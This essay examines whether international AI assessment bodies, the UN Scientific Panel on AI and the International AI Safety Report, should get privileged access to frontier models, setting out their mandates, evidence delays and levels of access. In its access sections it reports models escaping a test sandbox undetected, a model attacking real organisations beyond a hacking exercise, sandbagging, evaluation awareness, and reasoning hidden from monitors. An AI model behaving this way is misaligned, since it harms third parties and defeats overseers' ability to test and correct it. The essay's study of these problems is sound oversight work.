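# Should international scientific panels on AI get direct access to frontier models?

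## The two bodies and what their mandates allow

Two international groups of experts report to governments on the state of artificial intelligence (AI). The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN Panel, in August 2025. The International AI Safety Report, or Safety Report, grew out of a summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Both are assessment bodies, which means they collect existing research, judge its reliability, and report their overall conclusions to governments. Neither runs a laboratory or regulates anyone. The question of whether they should also get direct access to the most capable AI models arises because the companies that build those models hold much of the evidence about them.

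A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as the field advances. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, alter it and inspect its internal activity. Researchers call this white-box access. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep the weights private and sell use of the model over the internet. Their customers have black-box access, which means they can send inputs and receive outputs but cannot see what happens inside the model.

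An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Examples include a scored set of hacking exercises and a trial in which volunteers attempt a laboratory task with and without the model's help. Developers evaluate their own models and publish some of the results. Outsiders also run evaluations, usually through the same interface as any customer, but a few get privileged access. This is access to a model, or to information about it, that the public and ordinary customers do not have. It can include early access to an unreleased model, a version without the usual safety filters, and the developer's internal test records. Those with privileged access include national institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

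Testing a model is different from assessing the evidence about it. In the second edition of the Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They did not run those tests. They read what others had made available and judged how strong the evidence was. With access to the models, they could in principle have repeated the tests. Whether an assessment body may do that depends first on its mandate.

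### The UN Panel under resolution 79/325

The Panel's mandate comes from a four-page UN General Assembly resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (Resolution 79/325, 2025). The resolution also creates the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others that lasts up to two days.

The Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. They issue scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. These consist of one annual report, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and thematic briefs on single subjects when the members think them necessary.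 Members may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The Assembly limited the Panel's work to the non-military domain, but this limit is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because the same skill at finding software flaws can serve a bank's defenders or an army's hackers.

The resolution provided no new money. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to arrange secretariat support from existing resources, and encouraged states, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily, on condition that the contributions are public. The UN's technology envoy and his office coordinate the secretariat. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and no UN office reviews or approves the findings.

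The Assembly's four-page resolution gives the Panel no right to models, weights, test records or any other company data. The words "access" and "models" appear only in the paragraph on the Dialogue, where they concern developing countries' access to AI applications and the development of open models. Developers have no duty to cooperate, and a General Assembly resolution could hardly have imposed one on private companies. The EU's scientific panel, by comparison, works alongside a regulator that can demand documents. The resolution doesn't prohibit access either, so the Panel's members would be free to examine material that a developer offered voluntarily.

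How much the working groups could do depends on how the phrase "existing research" is read. On a narrow reading, a group that ran its own evaluation of a frontier model would be producing new research, which is outside the mandate. Repeating a published test is arguably part of "analysing" it, just as a referee might rerun an author's code. That argument seems fair for a straight replication, but weaker as the work becomes more original. Unpublished results from a developer's own tests are also existing research, and the wording does not stop the Panel from reading and weighing them. The mandate therefore fits the sharing of unpublished results better than it fits hands-on testing. A company scientist could also brief a working group under the clause on informal consultation. The paragraph on voluntary contributions might even cover donated model access, although the Assembly's only example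 was travel support for participants from developing countries.

The Panel has no procedure for handling confidential material. The Assembly required members to disclose conflicts of interest, but it did not specify who may hold confidential material, for how long, or whether a finding may rest on evidence that readers cannot check. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026) that governments could not agree on fuller operating principles and settled for a vague resolution out of expediency. The UN's climate panel has a plenary of governments that decides its rules of procedure, but the resolution does not set out how the UN Panel is to get any. If an access policy ever appears, it will most likely be in the Panel's own working methods.

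### What the 2025 drafts proposed

Governments negotiated the text between January and August 2025, with Costa Rica and Spain as facilitators. Neither the drafts nor the summaries that observers published at the time contain any proposal to give the Panel access to models or company data.

The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which the facilitators issued on 28 February at the start of the process, came closest to providing for model access. Under it, the Panel would have done horizon scanning, given early warnings, and started "targeted research on capacity-building gaps". Starting research goes beyond synthesis, but capacity-building, in UN usage, is about the skills, computers and institutions that poorer countries lack, not access to frontier models.

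Even that did not last. CADE, a civil-society project that followed the talks, summarised the next text, of 19 March, in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. That draft proposed an expert committee of 20, an advisory committee of 40, and an annual report on research trends; CADE's summary lists no power to start research. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* shows that the first revision, of 15 May, added the phrase about synthesising and analysing existing research. The phrase stayed in the final text. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, on 4 June, made the annual report non-prescriptive and had no clause on outside experts. Three weeks later, the United Nations' third revision (2025) added working groups and informal consultation,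 and required candidates to disclose their interests, which they had previously only been encouraged to do. The United Nations' fourth revision, in July, was close to the final wording.

The elements paper and the zero draft both had the Panel assess the capabilities of AI as well as its opportunities, risks and impacts, but the text from May onwards leaves out capabilities. It is unclear how significant this omission is. The UN's own FAQ still describes the Panel as analysing capabilities, and nobody can say much about the risks of a model without some idea of what it can do. Still, an express mandate to assess capabilities would have given the Panel a stronger case for access to the models.

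At least one group outside the negotiations saw the information problem. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, a paper for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argued that people in industry have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks". They suggested an industry advisory council that would meet the Panel's experts at least three times a year, on the theory that companies share more when the meetings are regular. The adopted resolution has no such council. Even the proposal provided only for discussions and would not have given anyone on the Panel a model to test.

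Access never came up, probably because the governments were occupied with other disputes. Oweke recalls one over how much influence governments should have on the Panel. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) highlights another, over plans for a later Assembly resolution on AI governance. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that when the text passed, the Group of 77 and China, speaking for developing countries, stressed capacity-building and a fair share in decisions. The absence of an access clause is therefore weak evidence that anyone considered the idea and rejected it.

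### The vote on the members, and the calendar

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, but in February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the appointment of the Panel's members. The Secretary-General's list passed by 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The US delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, is thus on record against one of the two bodies that might ask those developers for access.

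At the same meeting, the British delegate, who supported the Panel, urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to make those procedures public. His request bears directly on access.

The members' terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. They come from universities, civil society and business, and four of the 40, by Oweke's count, have their main job at a large US technology company. On 3 March they elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They first met in person in Madrid in April, and the United Nations scheduled the launch of their preliminary report for 1 July, days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva. The members therefore had under five months between appointment and publication, which was too little time to negotiate much access, even if they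 had wanted it. They have longer to prepare the next annual report, which will inform the second Dialogue in New York. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, gives the date of that Dialogue as May 2027.

Governments will have an obvious chance to change the Panel's mandate when the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session. The UN expects this review in 2027. The Compact is the 2024 agreement in which member states first committed to creating the Panel. At the review, the Assembly "may" consider whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference, and it could add an access clause if enough governments wanted one.

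### The Safety Report

The Safety Report has no equivalent of resolution 79/325. The governments at Bletchley wanted a shared evidence base on advanced AI, and Britain organised the work. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Shorter updates appear between editions. For example, the Second Key Update of November 2025, in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio and 68 co-authors, 2025), covers technical safeguards and risk management.

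More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, most of them from universities and research institutes, and over 100 experts contributed. Bengio, as chair, has final responsibility, and the writers had full discretion over the content. An advisory panel gave technical feedback only. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists panel members nominated by 29 countries, including China but not the United States, and by the UN, the EU and the OECD. Eighteen companies reviewed drafts of the report, including the developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The arrangement does not give the writers access to the companies' files in return.

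The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that calls it "a synthesis of the existing research", which is almost the UN Panel's formula. But the UN's wording has a quite different legal weight, because it belongs to a text that the whole General Assembly adopted. The disclaimer describes how the Safety Report's organisers chose to work, and presumably the chair and the British government could choose differently next time without a General Assembly vote. Bengio has already changed the scope once, dropping subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright from the 2026 edition to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN Panel. Access therefore matters more for the Safety Report than for its UN counterpart, because a report that keeps closer to the frontier needs more evidence that only developers hold.

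The Safety Report's secretariat is split between Mila and the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government. Some of the report's organisers therefore work for an organisation with access to information that the report's writers can't see. The published description of the process covers drafting and several rounds of review, but does not mention any way for the Institute's unpublished results to reach the writers.

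As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly announced a third edition. Bengio now chairs one body and co-chairs the other. It is unclear how long governments will want both.

### What "access" could mean

Giving these bodies access to frontier models could mean very different things. At a minimum, a developer would share the written results of evaluations it has already run. It could also provide an account like a customer's but with the safety filters off, a model that is not yet on sale, or, at most, the model's weights.

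Who gets access matters as much as what they get access to. Giving access to forty Panel members, who are spread across every region of the world and have other jobs, is very different from giving it to a working group of five, or to a national institute that runs the tests for an assessment body and reports back. The Safety Report's writers are an even looser group, and they can change with each edition.

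Whether access fits the mandates also depends on its purpose. Checking a figure that a company has already published stays close to both current mandates. Searching a model for dangers that nobody has tested for would mean the assessors were doing original research, and the UN Panel, at least, would probably need a new decision by the General Assembly to do that. The question is therefore what access developers should grant, to which people, and for which of these purposes.

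## How a report is built from published evidence, and what it misses

So far both bodies have written their reports from published papers, company reports and data, which any reader can obtain and check. How much direct access would add depends on what the bodies can already learn from these sources and what they miss.

### From the first question to the finished report

The Safety Report begins with a scope, which Bengio and colleagues set for the 2026 edition as three questions: what general-purpose AI can do now and might do by 2030, which new risks come with it, and how well the known ways of managing those risks work. The UN Panel had a wider remit and much less time. Its preliminary report of July 2026 covered seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety, after three months of work that included one three-day plenary and more than 60 online meetings (Independent International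 Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

The Panel did not explain how it chose or ranked its subjects. Within a week of the report's publication, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden raised this in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They asked why frontier AI and catastrophic risk got more room than the harms of systems already in use, and noted that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. Dignum is unlikely to oppose the idea of the Panel, since she sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

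Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, and their reference list has more than a thousand entries. It includes journal articles, preprints (papers posted online before peer review), blog posts, and the "system cards" in which developers describe a new model and their own tests of it. The writers also went beyond synthesizing existing literature by developing forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios for 2030 with the OECD.

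Much of this material never went through peer review, in which other specialists check a paper before a journal publishes it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) acknowledges this and gives its own criteria for a good source. The source should make an original contribution, engage with the existing literature, discuss objections in good faith, and describe its methods clearly and critically. These are sensible criteria for a piece of writing, but a paper can meet all of them and still report a result that nobody has reproduced.

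In the 2026 edition, an asterisk marks every reference that an AI company published or that has a majority of company authors. Such references are common. Bengio and colleagues name twelve language systems as examples, and eleven of the sources carry the asterisk, because the developer's own document is the standard reference for a model. The exception is the source for Apertus, an open model. The asterisk is useful, but it misses a university paper with exactly half its authors at a company, and it doesn't show how much the writers discounted a source because of where it came from. The Panel's list of 386 references has no such mark.

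Outside specialists read the Safety Report's early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the advisory panel of government nominees, to senior advisers such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu, and to reviewers from companies and about 30 civil-society organisations.

The company reviewers matter most for the question of access because some of them presumably know of unpublished results that bear on the draft. They could warn the writers that a claim is out of date, although the writers would still need something public to cite. The 18 companies listed as taking part in 2026 include neither xAI nor any Chinese developer, even though Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek are among the twelve examples.

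The Panel's report had less review of this kind. Nine rapporteurs from UN bodies and three editors from the United Nations University helped the Panel's members with the text, and the Panel left wider consultation with outside experts until after publication.

Under the principles that accompany the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, its writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree. The UN Panel's members declared a "broad consensus" and added that nobody was expected to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues object that this hides differences the Panel exists to document, since forty experts from different disciplines and regions must have disagreed about something. The objection is only partly fair, because the Panel does show readers where the literature disagrees, though not where its members did. On economics, for example, it presents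 both estimates that AI will add under 1% to productivity over ten years and a full-automation scenario in which output rises tenfold. It also contrasts falling employment among young American workers with near-zero effects in Denmark.

Both bodies time their reports to diplomatic meetings. The Safety Report came out shortly before a summit in India, and the Panel's report came out before the Global Dialogue.

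### How old the evidence gets

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before they have good evidence may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Panel takes up the same idea. Some of this dilemma is unavoidable, because effects on jobs or elections take years to appear and testing a model does not make them appear sooner. But basing a report on published literature adds a further delay, which can be quantified for one kind of capability.

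The benchmark data in the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI end in May 2026, and the Panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, according to the report's web page. Someone who consults the current report in April 2027 will therefore rely on evidence that is 11 months old. The Panel cites research that found a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of certain software tasks that leading AI agents can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. At that rate, task length would grow in 11 months by a factor of about 3 (2^(11/7)) to 6.7 (2^(11/4)). If at the cut-off the best agents could complete tasks that take an expert one day, they would by then be completing tasks that take three to seven days.

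| When someone reads the report | Age of the data | Growth if *d* = 7 months | Growth if *d* = 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026, at publication | 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| December 2026 | 7 months | 2.0 times | 3.4 times |
| April 2027 | 11 months | 3.0 times | 6.7 times |

The calculation holds only if the doubling time stays constant, and it may not. In a chart that the Panel adapted from Epoch AI, a research organisation, the doubling time is 6.6 months for the longer trend and 4.6 months for the period since October 2024. At 4.6 months, the factor for April 2027 is about 5. Progress could also slow. The result applies only to the length of software tasks. A test score out of 100 cannot keep doubling, and an agent that handles tasks five times as long is not necessarily five times as dangerous. The calculation also assumes that the reader has no other source of news,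 which is probably unrealistic for a large foreign ministry but less so for a small one.

Still, the delay can leave a report out of date. On CyberGym, a test in which an AI agent must reproduce known software vulnerabilities, the top score that the Panel reports rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. An official who relied on a year-old report would have thought that the best agents failed at most of these tasks.

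Most of the delay builds up after a report is published. The Panel took only about two months to go from its last data to a printed report, and the Safety Report took about as long. Access to models would therefore do little to reduce the delay. If a panel had full access to every frontier model but still published once a year, its readers in April would have almost the same problem.

Access could reduce a delay that the table leaves out. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, so even fresh public data lag behind the frontier. If that lag were three months, a figure chosen only for illustration, evidence from May 2026 would be 14 months behind the frontier by April 2027, and the factor would be 4 to 11 instead of 3 to 7. Only people with access to unreleased models could remove those three months.

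### Shorter reports between the annual ones

The simplest remedy is to publish more often. In August 2024, the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued for both a broad UN process on a cycle of several years and a separate, faster annual assessment of advanced AI led by scientists. Both bodies now aim to report annually, but even that is slow. In the foreword to the Safety Report's First Key Update, in October 2025, Bengio wrote that the field was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication, with significant changes in months and sometimes weeks.

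That update covered capabilities and came out nine months after the first edition. Without it, readers would have waited 13 months, until the next edition, for new capability figures. The same formula, counted from the publication dates, gives a growth factor of 2.4 to 4.8 over nine months and 3.6 to 9.5 over 13. By this measure, one update on capabilities made the figures a third to a half less out of date at their worst. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in November, covered safeguards and did not update the capability figures.

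Reports produced faster get less review. Thirteen people wrote the November update, and they thank three named people for comments, in addition to the advisory panel and senior advisers. Dozens of informal reviewers saw the full edition of February 2026, as did the companies and civil-society groups.

The UN Panel's equivalent is the thematic brief. Its members have so far named as subjects the environment, child safety, governance instruments, and particular sectors such as space, the courts and financial markets. Frontier capabilities are not among them, but the list is open-ended. A short brief on capabilities would be well worth having, and it would not require any company's agreement. If one appeared in December 2026 with data up to October, a reader in April 2027 would have evidence six months old instead of 11, and the factor would fall from 3–7 to about 2–3.

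### What developers leave out

Some results are never published, so faster publication does not help with them. Bengio and colleagues report that developers keep private much of what they know about a model's training data, the safety problems that came up during development and the results of internal evaluations. Companies have legitimate reasons to do this, including trade secrets and security. Withholding this information can also hide bad practice, such as training on copyrighted work without permission.

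The missing details often matter for safety. For instance, researchers have shown that a developer can keep a model from learning about biological threats by filtering its training data. An outsider who does not know what a company filtered will find it hard to judge whether its model has been limited in this way. Outsiders also cannot build a comparable model to study instead. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and on the trend they cite, the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027.

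Governments have only slightly better access to evidence. The Panel found that, apart from some legally required disclosures, "government experts primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share." Companies also design most of the safety tests they run on their own models. The Panel concludes that without rigorous third-party assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of AI safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

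This is probably the most important sentence in the Preliminary Report for the question of access, and the only source the Panel cites for it is the 2026 Safety Report. Bengio also has a leading role at both bodies, so a government that finds the same warning in both reports should not count it as two independent findings.

AI developers publish some unflattering results, such as their 2025 admissions about biological weapons, so the record is more mixed than in cases where drug companies withheld bad trial results. But readers can't tell how typical such admissions are, so they can't correct for what developers choose to publish. If every company exaggerated its results by 20%, an assessor could adjust for that, but an assessor can't adjust for unknown omissions that could skew the evidence in either direction.

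### Whose evidence it is

Even the published results come largely from the companies under assessment. Tucker and colleagues criticize the Preliminary Report most sharply on this point. They argue that the Panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, but then bases its claims about capabilities on evidence from developers or people close to them, without stating how it corrects for this.

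The doubling time of software tasks is not their best example. That figure comes from METR, a research group that runs its own evaluations, and Epoch AI's chart builds on METR's data. Neither organisation develops frontier models. Both may depend on developers for access, but that is a weaker criticism than saying that developers are assessing themselves.

The Panel's account of Anthropic's model Mythos fits the criticism better. The Panel describes how advanced models found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool. It cites Anthropic's announcement and an article by engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The Mozilla evidence is stronger because it comes from a user with something to lose. Firefox had 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Mozilla could report this only because it had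 access to a model that Anthropic was withholding from the general public. Privileged access did produce published evidence in this case, but Mozilla had the access and the Panel read about the results afterwards.

The Safety Report has the same weakness. Its *Second Key Update* charts how often attackers can trick AI models from several rival companies with hidden or manipulative instructions, and concludes that attackers given ten attempts succeed about half the time. The chart's source is a paper marked with an asterisk as industry-affiliated, as cited in a document by Anthropic, whose own model is on the chart. Nothing suggests that the numbers are wrong, and the asterisks let a careful reader trace where they came from, but it is odd for an independent comparison to rely on a document from one of the companies it compares.

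Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish its method for assessing evidence, use calibrated language about uncertainty, and change how it handles conflicts of interest. The first two seem right and would take very little effort. The Panel could also copy the Safety Report's asterisk. But no method of weighing evidence can make a developer's figure independent, because that requires someone else to run the test.

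### The case for published evidence

Despite these faults, the literature is still worth using as the basis for judging frontier models, mainly because anyone can check it, unlike confidential evidence. Tucker and colleagues could make their criticism only because they could read the Panel's sources. If the Panel had written that its members had seen private test results and found them reassuring, critics would have had no evidence to examine.

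A reader can check that a company reported a certain score, but often cannot check the score itself, because the model is closed or the test questions are private. Published evidence therefore offers less verification of a developer's internal results than it seems to. Even so, readers can challenge whoever published a figure, and other researchers can compare it with their own results.

Published evidence is also equally available to all forty members of the UN Panel. Access to models would be much harder to share equally, since the Panel expects national security concerns to restrict the most powerful models and finds that most countries lack the expertise to assess them. Members with accounts and clearances would soon know things that the others had to take on trust. That would seriously weaken the Panel, because its authority comes from including every region.

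Reading published research also costs less than testing models. The Panel notes that realistic tests, in which an agent works through a task in a simulated environment, cost far more to build than a quiz, and that few organisations have invested enough in them. The Panel does not need a developer's permission to read a published paper, so the developer cannot attach conditions or withdraw permission after an unwelcome chapter.

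Access to a model would do little to answer many of the Panel's questions. Its members list seven areas where they cannot yet draw confident conclusions: productivity, the labour market, chemical and biological misuse, the environment, the supply chain, the effectiveness of governance, and the effects on individuals and societies. Only chemical and biological misuse clearly calls for testing a frontier model. For several of the others, company records would be more useful, such as figures on energy and water use or anonymised data on what people use AI for.

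Published evidence is least adequate for assessing the safety of the models themselves. The Panel describes training a small program on a model's internal activity to detect whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can already try this on open-weight models, but the Panel says independent assessment of closed models may be possible only if trusted evaluators get deeper access than they have now.

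## What each level of access would reveal

Stephen Casper and colleagues set out the argument for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which reviews earlier research and reports no new experiments. They argued that an auditor with black-box access has to search an enormous space of possible inputs by trial and error, and can easily miss a failure that one unusual prompt would trigger. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a bad output. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to materials such as the developer's code, documentation and internal test results.

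Casper later helped turn this into a scale in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper distinguishes three things a developer can give an evaluator: use of the model, information about it, and time. It combines these into three levels. The middle level gives grey-box access, a partial view of the model's workings.

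| Level | Use of the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safeguards and the model's written reasoning | Minimal, such as the model's standing instructions and the topics excluded from its training data | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning and output probabilities | Adds how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
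| AL3 | White-box: adds internal activity and unrestricted fine-tuning | Adds detailed training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

Even AL1 gives much more access than a customer gets, and outside evaluators have often had less than that. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo, a research group, had under a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues took the figure of 20 days from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They designed the scale for tests of dangerous capabilities, so it leaves out some evidence that an assessment body might want more, such as staff interviews or records of how people use a model.

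### The public interface

An ordinary paid account lets an assessor measure what the public gets. Members of the UN Panel could use one to check how a chatbot responds to a user who claims to be 12, or whether it answers a question in Amharic as accurately as the same question in English. For questions like these, the product as sold, including its safeguards, is the right thing to test, and testing it requires no special permission.

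The public version of a model is the wrong one to test for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model released in two forms in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, as well as some harmless requests. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, and only vetted users get direct access to it. An assessor who asks Fable about a laboratory technique and gets no answer can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard blocked the answer.

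Usage limits may also prevent the assessor from collecting enough answers for a reliable figure. If the company replaces the model behind the product, nobody can repeat the test.

### The same model without its safeguards

A developer can switch off the filters that screen inputs and outputs, or supply a "helpful-only" version of the model that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. Either would help an assessor find out what the model could do for someone who got past its protections. That question is central to chemical and biological misuse, on which the UN Panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

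A model can still refuse a task after its filters are switched off. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, UK AISI tested whether a version with its safeguards off could break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The model declined to try in 64% of the runs, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). In the runs where it did try, it reportedly broke out without setting off an alarm 45% of the time.

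Tests at this level can also reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for. In a hacking exercise at UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had internet access and ran without the usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An assessor with a public account would have been unlikely to see this. With only 43 runs, however, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, even if they were a fair sample, and a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs would probably not have appeared.

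### Written reasoning and output probabilities

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an assessor who sees this text in full can sometimes tell why a model did something. After the hacking incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in simulated replicas and read the model's reasoning (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The written reasoning gave the researchers a lead that the actions alone would not have, but it was a poor guide to what the model could work out about its situation.

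Models' written reasoning is also becoming less complete. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let an observer catch a model misbehaving, and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. One of their measures is how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. The earlier models they tested could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about six minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the same student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网科技 reported. An assessor who reads only the written steps can now miss much of the reasoning.

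Access to output probabilities would let assessors measure how likely a model is to give a specific dangerous answer without generating thousands of responses. A model produces text by giving every possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability and then picking one. A user normally sees only the pick. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An assessor who wants a 95% chance therefore needs about 3/*p* attempts, or 30,000 if *p* is one in 10,000. An assessor who can see the probabilities can instead multiply together those of the answer's successive words and get the probability of that exact wording from a single pass. However, a model could word the same dangerous advice in countless ways, and the calculation covers only the wordings that somebody thought to check.

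### Permission to fine-tune

Fine-tuning is further training on examples that the assessor chooses. It can stop a model from refusing requests or teach it the format of an unfamiliar task. Testing the model afterwards gives a better estimate of the upper limit of its abilities than prompts alone can. Fine-tuning can also help detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. If brief training on a few correct answers raises the score sharply, the model probably had the ability already. Fine-tuning matters most for models that users can modify themselves, because the assessor can then test what those users could make.

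A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the assessor may have picked poor examples. In biology, good examples could themselves be hazardous, which would make it awkward to ask a UN working group to collect them.

Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer AL2, which includes fine-tuning and output probabilities. OpenAI, for example, has let outsiders fine-tune a model on their own data.

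### Internal activity and weights

With the weights, or an interface that exposes the same information, an assessor can train probes, the small honesty-detecting programs that the UN Panel describes. The assessor can also alter the model's internal activity directly, which sometimes brings out harmful behaviour that no prompt had produced. This access helps the assessor investigate what the model's outputs don't show, such as whether it has a backdoor (a hidden response to a secret trigger).

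Anthropic has published some readings of this kind for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviewed each transcript from a behavioural audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. A tester with black-box access could not have produced these figures. However, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how much the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection seems right, and outsiders with white-box access could help to fill this gap by suppressing the internal signal,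 rerunning the same tests and comparing the results.

A panel that used white-box methods on a closed model would be among the first outside evaluators to do so. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that none appeared to have piloted them. The weights would also leave much unexplained, because they contain no readable list of the training data and no record of what the company decided or why.

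### Internal documents, usage data and interviews

Testing a model is of little use for some questions, such as whether AI is speeding up AI development. The answer to that question depends on a company's records of its computing, its staff and the scores of successive models. METR, whose data on task length the UN Panel used, spent eleven weeks on this question at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff held about 15 interviews. They saw figures on the computing used for each kind of training, test scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model.

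METR mainly measured how fast Anthropic's scores rose on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and that date, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on about twice the earlier rate and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but called that judgment substantially uncertain.

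METR's evaluators state in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so the public has METR's conclusion but only the weaker part of the case for it. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on it. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure what to make of it.

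In another case, a private document differed noticeably from its public version. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said its research had accelerated by less than a factor of two. According to the commentator Brinsa, in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own threshold for an early warning. Someone who read only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect that the models had crossed it.

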